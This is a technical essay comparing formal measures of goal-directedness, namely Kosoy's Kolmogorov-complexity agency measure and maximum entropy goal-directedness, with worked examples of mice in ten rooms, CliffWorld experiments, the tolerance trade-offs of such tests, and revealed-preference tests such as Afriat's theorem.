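Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents for AI alignment, proposed a measure that gives a number of bits in place of a probability. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. For a policy π, the measure is

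g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. U is a utility function, and M is a universal computer that represents the agent's beliefs. Each M defines the prior used to calculate expected utility, a Solomonoff prior that gives more probability to environments with shorter programs on M.

To score a policy π, an observer chooses a goal and a set of beliefs, and finds the simplest policy that does at least as well as π by that goal and those beliefs. The observer then subtracts the length of the description of the goal and beliefs from the length of that policy's description. The score is the largest difference over all choices of goal and beliefs. A high score means that the goal is easy to state but hard to pursue as well as π does. If the goal is to act as π acts, its description is about as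 long as that of π, so the difference is around zero or below.

This measure doesn't need a tolerance or an error model. When a policy makes mistakes, more policies do at least as well as it does, and the simplest of them is likely to be shorter. The score therefore falls gradually as performance gets worse, with no threshold between passing and failing.

Kosoy lists a few easily checked properties of the score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score. The score of any computable policy is at most about K(π), so Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can still have arbitrarily high scores. Changing the computer that defines K shifts every score by at most a fixed amount.

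She also considers a version based on the share of policies that do at least as well:

g′(π) = max over U and M of [ log₂(1 / share) − K(U, M) ]

The share weights policies by a Solomonoff prior, so shorter programs count for more. A share of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. Up to a constant, g′ can't exceed g, because the simplest policy that does well enough already contributes 2^(−K(π′)) to the share. Whether the two are equal up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers g, for which she knows of policies that reach high scores, with almost every bit of their description contributing to the score.

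### Counting bits in the ten rooms

Giving all 1,024 policies equal weight makes the share easy to calculate. The last column of the table uses an assumed 3 bits for describing the cheese goal and leaves out the bits needed to describe beliefs.

| Wrong doors | Policies that do at least as well | Bits earned | After paying 3 bits for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 | 11 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
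| 2 | 56 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 176 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

A mouse that opens three wrong doors still scores 2.5 bits before the penalty for the goal's complexity, because only about 17% of random mice find at least seven cheeses. Its likelihood ratio against random choice was below 1 because a mouse that rarely chooses wrongly is less likely than a random mouse to find exactly seven.

Subtracting the length of the goal's code from a policy's score also corrects for searching through many goals. For any one goal, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all policies can score b bits or more. Searching through many goals gives each policy more chances to score highly by luck, but to have b bits left after subtracting the length of an n-bit goal, a policy must score at least b + n bits. At most a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁾ of policies can do this for any one n-bit goal. If no goal's code is the beginning of another's, the fractions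 2⁻ⁿ add up to at most 1, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of policies can have b bits left for at least one goal. In the ten rooms, at most 64 of the 1,024 policies can have 4 bits left, however many goals the tester tries.

Similarly, Kosoy conjectures that if a program generates policies using random bits, their average score on her full measure is at most about the length of that program. Such policies are nearly always complicated, because most long strings of random bits have no short description, but she expects their complexity to serve no goal.

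The drawback of equal weights is that a mouse that always turns left can score as highly as the perfect cheese-finder. If "turn left" also takes 3 bits to describe as a goal, both mice have 7 bits left after subtracting the length of their goal. Weighting policies by simplicity corrects this. Suppose that "always left" and "always right" each have an extra weight of 1/8, and that all 1,024 policies share the remaining 3/4 equally. The mouse that always turns left then scores only 3 bits for fitting the goal of turning left, which leaves nothing after the subtraction. The perfect cheese-finder scores 10.4 bits, which leaves 7.4.

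When eight pieces of cheese are behind left-hand doors, these weights also lower every eight-cheese mouse's score for the cheese goal, from 4.2 bits to 2.6, because a mouse could do equally well just by turning left. The score falls even for an eight-cheese mouse that often turns right, since for a given goal Kosoy's measure depends only on how well a policy does, not on which choices it makes. The agent-and-device comparison, by contrast, rated the three eight-cheese mice very differently.

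### When the best policy is a short program

The full measure would give even the perfect mouse a score near zero, because a simple goal can't require complicated behaviour in the ten rooms. If the mouse can smell cheese, the policy "follow the smell" is about as short as the goal "get cheese", so almost nothing is left after subtraction. If it can't smell cheese, it needs to know where the pieces are. That information makes the policy longer, but it also makes the beliefs longer, and K(U, M) includes the length of the beliefs.

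A harder task does not necessarily raise a policy's score. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is quite short, though it would take an extremely long time to choose a move. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so explicit optimisation of this kind counts as simple. Since g(π) is at most about K(π), the policy this program follows has a low score, even though many people would consider the program a model case of pursuing a goal.

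*Goals and short descriptions* draws nearly the opposite lesson from algorithmic complexity. It compares two programs for a simple game, one that searches using the rules and one that follows a long list of if-else statements. Shah points out that, in such a pair, the searching program would still win if the winning conditions changed, but the list would not. The essay proposes complexity as another difference between systems with and without goals. Kosoy's measure gives the two programs the same score if they make the same moves, because K(π) depends on the shortest program for a behaviour, not on the program that actually runs.

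One remedy is to penalise policies for computing time, as the speed prior does for devices. Exhaustive search then incurs a large penalty, and playing chess well at a reasonable speed requires many bits of stored knowledge, as AlphaGo's network does for Go. The goal of winning at chess still has a short description, so a fast, skilled player could earn a high score. Kosoy says her definition inherits the problems of AIXI and will eventually need a similar change, to priors and complexity measures suited to limited computation.

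### What a tester could compute

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A tester can show that K(x) is low by finding a short program for x, but has no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. A short program for a policy therefore proves that its score is low. Proving that a score is high is harder, because the tester would have to show that every policy that does as well is complex, and no such proof is available beyond a certain level of complexity.

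The maximum over goals and beliefs is a second difficulty. Xu and Rivera point out that it covers all utility functions and all universal Turing machines, and they offer their own sampling method as a more practical substitute. They call Orseau and colleagues' treatment of devices more elegant than their own uniform sampling of policies, but note that the method was tested only on small grids. Of Kosoy's versions, the share-based one is the easiest to approximate. If the goal is fixed and a computer can sample from the prior, a tester could draw policies and count how many do at least as well as the policy being tested. Scores of around 10 bits need a few thousand draws, and each further bit doubles the number.

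The choice of reference machine matters most when scores are low. The length of a description can differ between two programming languages by up to the length of a translator between them. If the translator takes 500 bits, a score of a million bits means nearly the same thing in both languages, but the 10 bits available in the ten rooms are meaningless without naming the language. One language might describe "cheese" in 3 bits and another in 300. A tester working with small examples is therefore choosing which goals count as simple by choosing the language, even when this seems to follow from the formula.

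Kosoy considers a narrower version, g₀, that fixes the agent's beliefs in advance and leaves only the goal to be inferred. g₀ stays nearly the same if the tester changes the machine that measures complexity, but not if the tester changes the beliefs. Kosoy hopes that for policies with high scores, the best-fitting goal also stays fairly stable when that machine changes. She does not expect this for arbitrary policies, since a rock, for example, has no canonical utility function. Her first precise conjecture, that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent near every possible history, was false as stated, though other versions may hold.

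The goal is hardest to identify for imperfect policies, which are the ones a tolerant test is meant for. Kosoy wants to use the inferred goal to build an AI system that pursues a person's aims better than the person does. She presumes that the goal can be recovered more or less perfectly only as the score approaches infinity, where the person's policy is already optimal and can't be improved. At any finite score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

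## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues presented maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. It formalises the idea that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal predicts its choices better than chance does. Unlike Kosoy's measure, MEG has no penalty for complexity and can be computed for small environments.

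A goal alone does not say how an agent will behave, because agents with the same goal can differ in competence. MEG therefore uses a family of model policies for each utility function. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, the tester takes the most random policy that reaches it. This applies the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that fits the known facts, since any other choice adds an assumption. The score is the advantage over chance of the model that best predicts the observed policy π:

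MEG(π) = max over models m of E_π [ Σₜ ( ln m(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here k is the number of actions available at each step, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse that makes a single choice and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Each model policy goes towards the cheese with some fixed probability, and the best prediction comes from the model with probability 0.8. The calculation is:

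- average log-probability under the best model: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- log-probability under a coin flip: ln ½ = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log-probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69 nats. The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has a MEG 28% as large.

Over the ten choices in the ten-room example, MEG is 1.93 nats for the 80% mouse and 6.93 for the perfect one. A deterministic mouse that finds exactly eight cheeses also scores 1.93, because the best model gives its choices a log-probability of 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2. A score of 1.93 nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 6.9 against random choice. The comparison of agents with devices gave the same mouse a ratio of 2.1 when the slip rate was unknown, because it averaged over all slip rates, while MEG uses the best-fitting one.

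A tester who has only records of behaviour can replace E_π with the average over those records. The resulting estimate is biased upwards because the best model is chosen after seeing the data, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as unbiased. For example, a mouse that picks doors at random has a MEG of 0, but a single walk on which it happens to find eight cheeses gives an estimate of 1.93. The error shrinks with more recorded walks.

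### Why the models are soft-optimal

A policy's randomness here means its causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as the expected sum of the entropies of the policy's action choices, each conditioned on the current state. Causal entropy excludes the environment's randomness, because including it would tend to make the most random policy choose actions just because their outcomes are uncertain.

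To find the most random policy with a given expected utility, we can maximise

entropy + β × expected utility

and adjust β until the policy reaches the required level. For a single choice, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is its utility. For a series of choices, we can work backwards from the last step:

Qₜ(s, a) = expected reward at step t + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

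Vₜ(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Qₜ(s, a))

m(a | s) = exp(β [Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)])

The sum is over the available actions, and V is zero after the last step. These are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version that includes β in the reward.

The resulting policies are soft-optimal, but Q differs from the Q in the simple formula given earlier. It is now calculated by assuming that the agent will make soft-optimal rather than optimal choices after the current step, so it also includes some credit for the randomness of those choices.

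Here β can also be negative, which gives a policy that does worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in an MDP there is exactly one soft-optimal policy for each attainable level of expected utility, so searching through the whole family only requires varying β. Their algorithm does this in four steps:

1. Start with any β.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations and compute the model's expected utility.
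3. Subtract this from the observed policy's expected utility, and add a small multiple of the difference to β.
4. Repeat until β settles, then compute the score.

Suppose getting the cheese gives the one-choice mouse a utility of +1 and missing it gives −1. The 80% mouse then has an expected utility of 0.6. If β starts at 0 and each step adds the whole difference between 0.6 and the expected utility predicted at the current β, β becomes 0.6, then 0.663, then 0.683, and approaches ln 2, about 0.693. The search cannot get stuck at a local maximum, because prediction quality is concave in β. For an optimal policy, the best β is infinite, so the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges to a finite value.

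The method adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which expresses the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the original method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no recorded behaviour is impossible under the model. A tester who already has a utility function could insert it into the soft-optimal formula with β = 1, but the result would depend on the utility function's units. MacDermott and colleagues give predictive accuracies of −0.13 for a utility function and −0.018 for its double, which are the values for a mouse that always finds the cheese. For a mouse that finds it 80% of the time, doubling the utility function lowers the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is below the coin flip's −0.69. Fitting β avoids this problem because doubling the utility function halves the best β.

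### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of MEG. One is that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. MEG therefore passes the check on units that a fixed loss and a fixed percentage of the optimum both fail.

The score ranges from zero, for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, to the sum of ln k over all decisions, for a policy that is the only optimal one. This maximum rises with the number of decisions and actions, so a perfect mouse scores 6.93 nats in ten rooms with two doors each and 10.99 if each room has three. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a larger problem offers more opportunity to see such evidence. To compare environments, a tester could divide each score by its maximum.

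Finally, a system has a MEG of zero for anything it cannot influence. A mouse's choice of doors does not affect the weather, so every policy has the same expected utility for sunshine, and the most random policy with that utility chooses doors uniformly at random. Dennett's lectern also has a MEG of zero, because it can do only one thing (k = 1).

Because the multiplier can be negative, the first property has the odd consequence that a policy has the same MEG for a utility function as for its opposite. A mouse that avoids every piece of cheese scores 6.93 for the goal of getting cheese, the same as the mouse that finds every piece. The agent-and-device comparison had the same problem when slip rates could go up to 1. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a level of performance is to be an accident. They also suggest a fix, making the score negative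 when the policy does worse than chance.

### A score for achievement

In an MDP with a known utility function, MEG depends on the policy only through its expected utility. This follows from the soft Bellman equations in a few lines. The log-probability of an action under a model with parameter β is

ln m(aₜ | sₜ) = β [Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)]

Replacing Q by its definition and averaging over what happens under π gives

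E_π[ln m(aₜ | sₜ)] = β E_π[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)]

When we add this up over n steps, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only the value of the starting state remains. If J(π) is the expected utility of π, the total is

E_π[Σₜ ln m(aₜ | sₜ)] = β J(π) − β E[V₁(s₁)]

The last term depends on β and the environment but not on π, since a policy cannot influence where it starts. Therefore

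MEG(π) = max over β of { β J(π) − β E[V₁(s₁)] } + n ln k

and two policies with the same J have the same score. The gradient that MacDermott and colleagues use to update β confirms this. It equals the observed policy's expected utility minus the model's, and at β = 0 the score is zero for every policy, so nothing else about π can enter. With discounting, the terms still cancel if the log-probabilities are discounted at the same rate, which is how Gleave and Toyer define causal entropy for discounted rewards.

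The best model has the same expected utility as π, which leads to a simpler description of the score:

MEG(π) = n ln k − (entropy of the most random policy that does equally well)

For the eight-cheese mouse, this is 6.93 − 5.00 = 1.93. The formula measures how much randomness any policy must give up to do as well as this one. All three eight-cheese mice score 1.93, including the one that always turns left. The comparison with a left-turning device distinguished between them, but MEG does not, because it compares a policy only with chance.

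This is surprising for a measure based on Dennett's idea, because assuming a goal can help to predict moves that do not achieve it. The hiker on the ten-place cliff path makes nine correct choices and then steps over the edge. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices, 1,023 fail to reach the hut (counting choices after a fall, which have no effect), so this hiker's MEG is ln(1,024/1,023), or about 0.001 nats. The mouse that makes nine correct choices out of ten scores 3.68 nats, because its one mistake loses only one piece.

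A model with a high β predicts the hiker's first nine choices well, but it gives the last one so little probability that the loss outweighs the gain. Similarly, if AlphaZero's play is treated as part of the environment, and AlphaGo and a random player both lose every game, AlphaGo's MEG for winning is zero, even though its moves are far from random. Shimi wanted his measure of focus to credit players who try hard and fail, but known-utility MEG gives them little credit because it measures achievement relative to chance.

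### Compared with counting policies

MEG depends only on expected utility, so a natural comparison is the share of policies that do at least as well, which is the basis of the second version of Kosoy's measure. The table gives both in nats for the ten rooms, with no penalty for the complexity of the goal.

| Wrong doors | MEG | Minus the log of the share doing at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
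| 1 | 3.68 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 6.93 | 0 |

For mice that do at least as well as chance, MEG is never the larger of the two. The reason is a Chernoff bound, a standard way of limiting the probability of an extreme total. Take any positive β and average exp(β × (cheeses − 8)) over all 1,024 policies. Each policy that finds at least eight pieces contributes at least 1 to this sum, and the others contribute something positive, so

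share finding at least 8 ≤ [(1 + e^β) / 2]¹⁰ × e^(−8β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = ln 4, where it is 0.146, or e^(−1.93), and 1.93 is the MEG of the eight-cheese mouse. The true share is 56/1,024, about 0.055, so the bound is too high by a factor of 2.7. The bound is exact for the perfect mouse because only one policy does as well. The same argument works for random sequences of actions in any deterministic environment with a fixed starting state.

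If a policy beats chance, a tester can therefore use e^(−MEG) as a cautious estimate of the share of random policies that would do at least as well. Estimating this share by sampling is impractical when good policies are rare. A score of 20 nats, for example, corresponds to a share of at most one in 485 million. Computing MEG only requires solving the soft Bellman equations. The two measures disagree completely about the mouse that never finds cheese. Every policy does at least as well as that mouse, so the share-based measure gives it a score of zero.

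### When the goal is unknown

For a set of candidate utility functions, MEG is the highest score any of them gives. The candidates can be the possible settings of a neural network that assigns a reward to each state. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters and β to improve the prediction. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

The candidate utility functions do not have to be linear, which can matter in practice. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm from the software library imitation. In the library's tutorial *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a small grid, the expert policy earns about 325 points per episode. A reward function that is linear in the grid coordinates leads to a policy that earns 116, while a network with one hidden layer leads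 to one that earns 325. A utility function can predict behaviour very well without being the one that produced it. The network's reward function differs from the true one by giving the squares below the goal almost as much reward as the goal itself, because wind will eventually blow the agent upwards.

The tester may instead only suspect what the system cares about. MacDermott and colleagues define MEG for a set of target variables as the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the target for the one-choice mouse is whether it gets the cheese, only three utility functions are really different: higher utility for getting the cheese, higher utility for not getting it, and equal utility for both.

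With more outcomes, this freedom can inflate the score. Suppose the target in the ten rooms is the total number of cheeses, and each state includes the count so far. The deterministic eight-cheese mouse now scores best for the goal of finding *exactly* eight. Random play finds exactly eight with probability 45/1,024, so the mouse's score rises from 1.93 nats to ln(1,024/45), or 3.12. The mouse that takes the cheese door with probability 0.8 stays at 1.93, because its total varies. A deterministic mouse that finds five pieces, no better than chance, gets ln(1,024/252), or 1.40 nats, for "exactly five". Kosoy's measure corrects for searching over goals in this way by subtracting the length of the goal's description. MEG has no such correction, so the tester can limit the inflation only through the choice of variables.

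Target variables also lead to a theorem about instrumental goals, which are things a system wants as a means to something else. Suppose that a gardener's choices affect the harvest only through the health of the plants. The theorem implies that the gardener has at least as high a MEG for the plants' health as for the harvest. For any utility function over harvests, we can give each state of the plants the average utility of the harvests it leads to. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so every model policy for the harvest is also one for the plants' health. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a tester does not have to look arbitrarily far ahead, because a system that is goal-directed about next week is also goal-directed about tomorrow. This holds only if the system affects next week entirely through tomorrow's variables.

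### Scores in CliffWorld

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. The top-row squares between these corners are a cliff. At each step, wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal square earns 10, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1. For unknown-utility MEG, the candidates were reward functions over states, represented by a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

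One experiment measured epsilon-greedy policies. The other measured optimal policies while widening the goal region from one square to four. The table gives MacDermott and colleagues' scores in nats, with the unknown-utility scores averaged over several runs.

| Policy | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
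| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The known-utility score falls by more than half when the goal widens from one square to three. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easier task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This explanation does not cover the score's slight rise at four squares. The unknown-utility score hardly changes, because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares and so does equally well on a narrower goal that fewer policies achieve.

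For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score is 3.5 nats lower than the known-utility score. If the network can represent the true reward function, the maximum over all candidates must be at least as high as the known-utility score. The difference is only slightly larger than the reported spread of 2.6, but it is consistent with the warning that the search may find only a lower bound.

The known-utility scores of the epsilon-greedy policies are harder to explain. These policies become optimal as ε approaches 0, so their scores should approach the optimal policy's. If both experiments used the one-square goal and the same episode length, making 10% of the choices random lowers the score from 37.8 to 2.4, a fall of 94%. In the ten rooms, a mouse with ε = 0.1 scores 71% of the maximum, and its score falls by 94% only when ε reaches about 0.7.

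Mistakes with severe consequences could in principle cause such a fall. On a cliff path of 50 places where one wrong step loses everything, a hiker with ε = 0.1 reaches the hut with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, and scores 2.4 nats, compared with 34.7 for a perfect hiker. However, in the imitation tutorial, which uses a narrower version of CliffWorld, every episode lasts exactly 40 steps, even for policies that score badly. If the experiments worked the same way, an agent that landed on a cliff square lost some points but could keep walking.

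Different episode lengths are another possible cause. MacDermott and colleagues do not state the length for either experiment, and the imitation library's documentation does not settle it, since another of its pages, *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)*, uses episodes of 8 steps. The scores do imply a minimum length. If the agent chooses among four directions, no policy can score more than ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 steps. An epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 can score at most 1.04 nats per step, because no model can predict a policy that acts partly at random better than the policy's own probabilities do. Its unknown-utility score of 26.1 therefore requires at least 26 steps. Unless the two columns of scores came from different environments, both experiments had long episodes, and a switch to episodes of 8 steps cannot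 explain the 2.4.

The known-utility scores from the two experiments might differ because of a different goal region, a different starting policy for the epsilon-greedy versions, or a search that stopped before β reached its best value. Until someone reruns both experiments with the same settings, the two sets of scores should not be compared. Within the epsilon-greedy experiment, both kinds of MEG fall almost to zero as the policy becomes more random. The tenfold difference between them at ε = 0.1 has no established explanation, but the network may have found a reward function under which slips lose less reward than they do under the true one.

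### Variables, shifts and cost

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the tester chooses. If the target is the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. Excluding actions from the target addresses the objection that every policy maximises some utility function. In the two-state example, suppose that the target is the state and that rewards do not change over time. Over an even number of steps, a policy that alternates between A and B scores zero because it spends half its time in each state, as random moves do on average. A policy that settles in one state scores ln 2 per step. If the target is instead the whole sequence of states, every action can be inferred from it, and the alternating policy also scores ln 2 per step.

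The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable the system pursues. A mouse looking for warmth may seem aimless to a tester who records only cheese. The score can also change with how finely the tester divides a variable. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness.

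The score is also limited to the conditions under which the tester measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first action can spend the rest of their time in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the environment and measuring again, because a true goal will still predict behaviour and a spurious one will not. The idea comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the workings of its environment change. For the mouse that always turns left, moving the cheese so that only five pieces are on the left reduces its MEG for cheese from 1.93 to 0.

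A third limit is that MEG can be hard to compute. A tester cannot compute it from passive observation alone, because the calculation requires running model policies in the environment. The algorithm also solves the soft Bellman equations again for every update of β, which is easy for 40 squares but may be impossible for a large environment. Approximate methods exist, but they make even the lower bound approximate. MacDermott and colleagues planned to apply MEG to the hidden states of neural networks, which would take account of more than behaviour.

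No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend MEG or to compute it for a large system. Researchers who test language models have used other scores. Arghal and colleagues measured the share of optimal moves, the randomness of the agent's choices, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of difference) between its action probabilities and those of an optimal policy. Both the randomness and the divergence increased with maze size and the number of obstacles. A step-by-step comparison of this kind gives the falling hiker credit for nine good choices but does not measure how much harm the tenth does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores agents relative to their capabilities, so an agent that does its best can get full marks on a task it does not solve perfectly. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

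## How much tolerance a test can afford

A cheese-seeking mouse that picks the wrong door in one room out of ten, on average, will usually fail a strict test. If the tester forgives a few mistakes, more of these mice pass, but so do more mice that pick doors at random. The tester has to balance false negatives (goal-directed policies that fail) against false positives (goalless policies that pass).

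In the ten rooms, both rates are easy to calculate. If a mouse takes the wrong door with probability q in each room, independently of the other rooms, its chance of making at most k mistakes is

P(at most k mistakes) = Σ C(10, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(10 − j)

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k. A cheese-seeker with a 10% slip rate has q = 0.1, and a mouse that picks doors at random has q = 0.5. With q = 0.5, the formula also gives the share of the 1,024 deterministic policies that pass.

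| Errors allowed | Cheese-seeker passes | Random policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 37.7% |

Forgiving one mistake more than doubles the cheese-seeker's pass rate and lets only one more random policy in a hundred pass. Forgiving a third mistake lets nearly another 12% of the random policies pass, while the cheese-seeker's pass rate rises by less than 6 points. Forgiving a fourth mostly lets more random policies pass and barely raises the cheese-seeker's pass rate.

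### When the tester has to search for the goal

These figures apply when the tester knows the mouse is after cheese. Suppose instead that the tester has 16 candidate goals, each a pattern of ten doors. One pattern might be the cheese doors, another all the left-hand doors, and another alternating left and right doors. A policy passes if it comes close enough to any of the 16 patterns.

If the test allows no errors, each pattern matches one policy, so the 16 patterns match at most 16 of the 1,024 policies (1.6%). If it allows up to one error, each pattern matches 11 policies, and together they match at most 176 (17.2%). If it allows up to two, each pattern matches 56, and together they match at most 896 (87.5%).

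These are upper limits because a policy close to two patterns counts only once. Sixteen well-separated patterns can reach the limit for one error but not for two. To avoid any overlap at two errors, every pair of patterns would have to differ in at least five rooms, and at most 12 patterns of ten doors can do that. If the tester draws the 16 patterns at random and allows two errors, an average of 59% of policies pass, which is still too many for the test to be useful.

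The general rule is

false-positive rate ≤ number of candidate goals × share of policies within the tolerance of one goal

The effects of allowing more errors and considering more goals therefore multiply. With ten rooms, allowing two errors instead of none multiplies the limit on the false-positive rate by 56, and considering 16 goals instead of one multiplies it by 16. A tester who wants to guarantee a rate of at most 5% can consider 51 goals if the test allows no errors, four if it allows one, and none if it allows two. A simplicity prior is another way to consider a rich class of goals while limiting false positives.

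When a test tolerates many errors, most policies can pass even if the tester considers only two goals. If the tester allows four errors and considers both seeking cheese and avoiding it, a policy fails only if it finds exactly five pieces. The other 772 policies, 75% of the total, pass.

### What ten more rooms would change

A test that uses a longer walk can allow both tolerance and a choice of goals. The next table shows the same calculation for twenty rooms, again with a 10% slip rate.

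| Errors allowed in 20 rooms | Cheese-seeker passes | Random policy passes, one goal | Random policy passes, 16 goals (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 86.7% | 0.13% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 95.7% | 0.59% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 2.07% | 33.1% |

Allowing four errors in twenty rooms tolerates the same proportion of mistakes as allowing two in ten, but it lowers the upper limit on the share of random policies that pass with 16 goals from 87.5% to 9.5%. The cheese-seeker also passes slightly more often. A tester who can accept missing 13% of cheese-seekers can allow only three errors, which reduces false positives to about 2%.

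If the tester forgives mistakes in up to 20% of rooms, however long the walk, the share of policies within the tolerance of a given goal is at most 2^(−0.278n) for a walk of n rooms. This is the same Chernoff bound that linked maximum entropy goal-directedness to the share of policies that do at least as well. On long walks, the tester needs about 3.6 more rooms to offset each doubling of the number of goals, compared with one more room when no mistakes are forgiven.

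Adding rooms does not help if the number of goals grows too quickly. If every list of doors counts as a goal, each additional room doubles the number of goals, and every policy still passes. The rooms also have to be new, because a mouse with a deterministic policy makes the same choices each time it walks through the same ten rooms. If it has no goal but passes once by luck, it will pass every time.

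More observations make false negatives more likely under the strict test. The cheese-seeker's chance of a perfect record falls from 35% in ten rooms to 12% in twenty. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) argues that the usual tests in economics have the same problem, because with enough data they reject even nearly optimal behaviour. Varian considered exact optimality an uninteresting hypothesis, because hardly any firm or consumer satisfies it and near-optimality is just as good for most purposes.

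### Afriat's theorem

Economists face this trade-off when they test whether a shopper's purchases maximise a utility function. They can see the prices and purchases but must infer the goal. If they allowed every utility function, any purchases would pass the test, just as any policy would, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could buy anything (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists therefore assume that the shopper always prefers some slightly different basket to the one she has, which holds if more of every good is better.

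This assumption lets us infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases. If she buys one basket when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, she strictly prefers the first, because she could have bought the other and spent the change on something she wanted. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of such comparisons in which at least one preference is strict.

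Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, has a two-purchase example of a violation. With his amounts multiplied by ten, a shopper has €10 to spend on apples and pears each week:

| | Price of apples per kilo | Price of pears per kilo | Purchase | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €0.50 | €1.00 | 4 kg of apples, 8 kg of pears | €5 |
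| Week 2 | €1.00 | €0.50 | 10 kg of apples | €8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the ten kilos of apples for €5, so she prefers the mixed basket. In week 2 she could have bought the mixed basket for €8, so she prefers the apples. No utility function for which more is better fits both choices.

Every utility maximiser of this kind satisfies GARP, because going round a cycle would make a basket better than itself. Afriat's theorem (1967) proves the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous and increasing utility function that all the purchases maximise. GARP is therefore an exact test for this class of goals, and the economist doesn't have to list the candidate utility functions.

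The proof works by finding a utility level u and a positive number λ for each purchase, where λ is roughly the value of an additional euro at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of basket s at the prices of t − amount spent at t]

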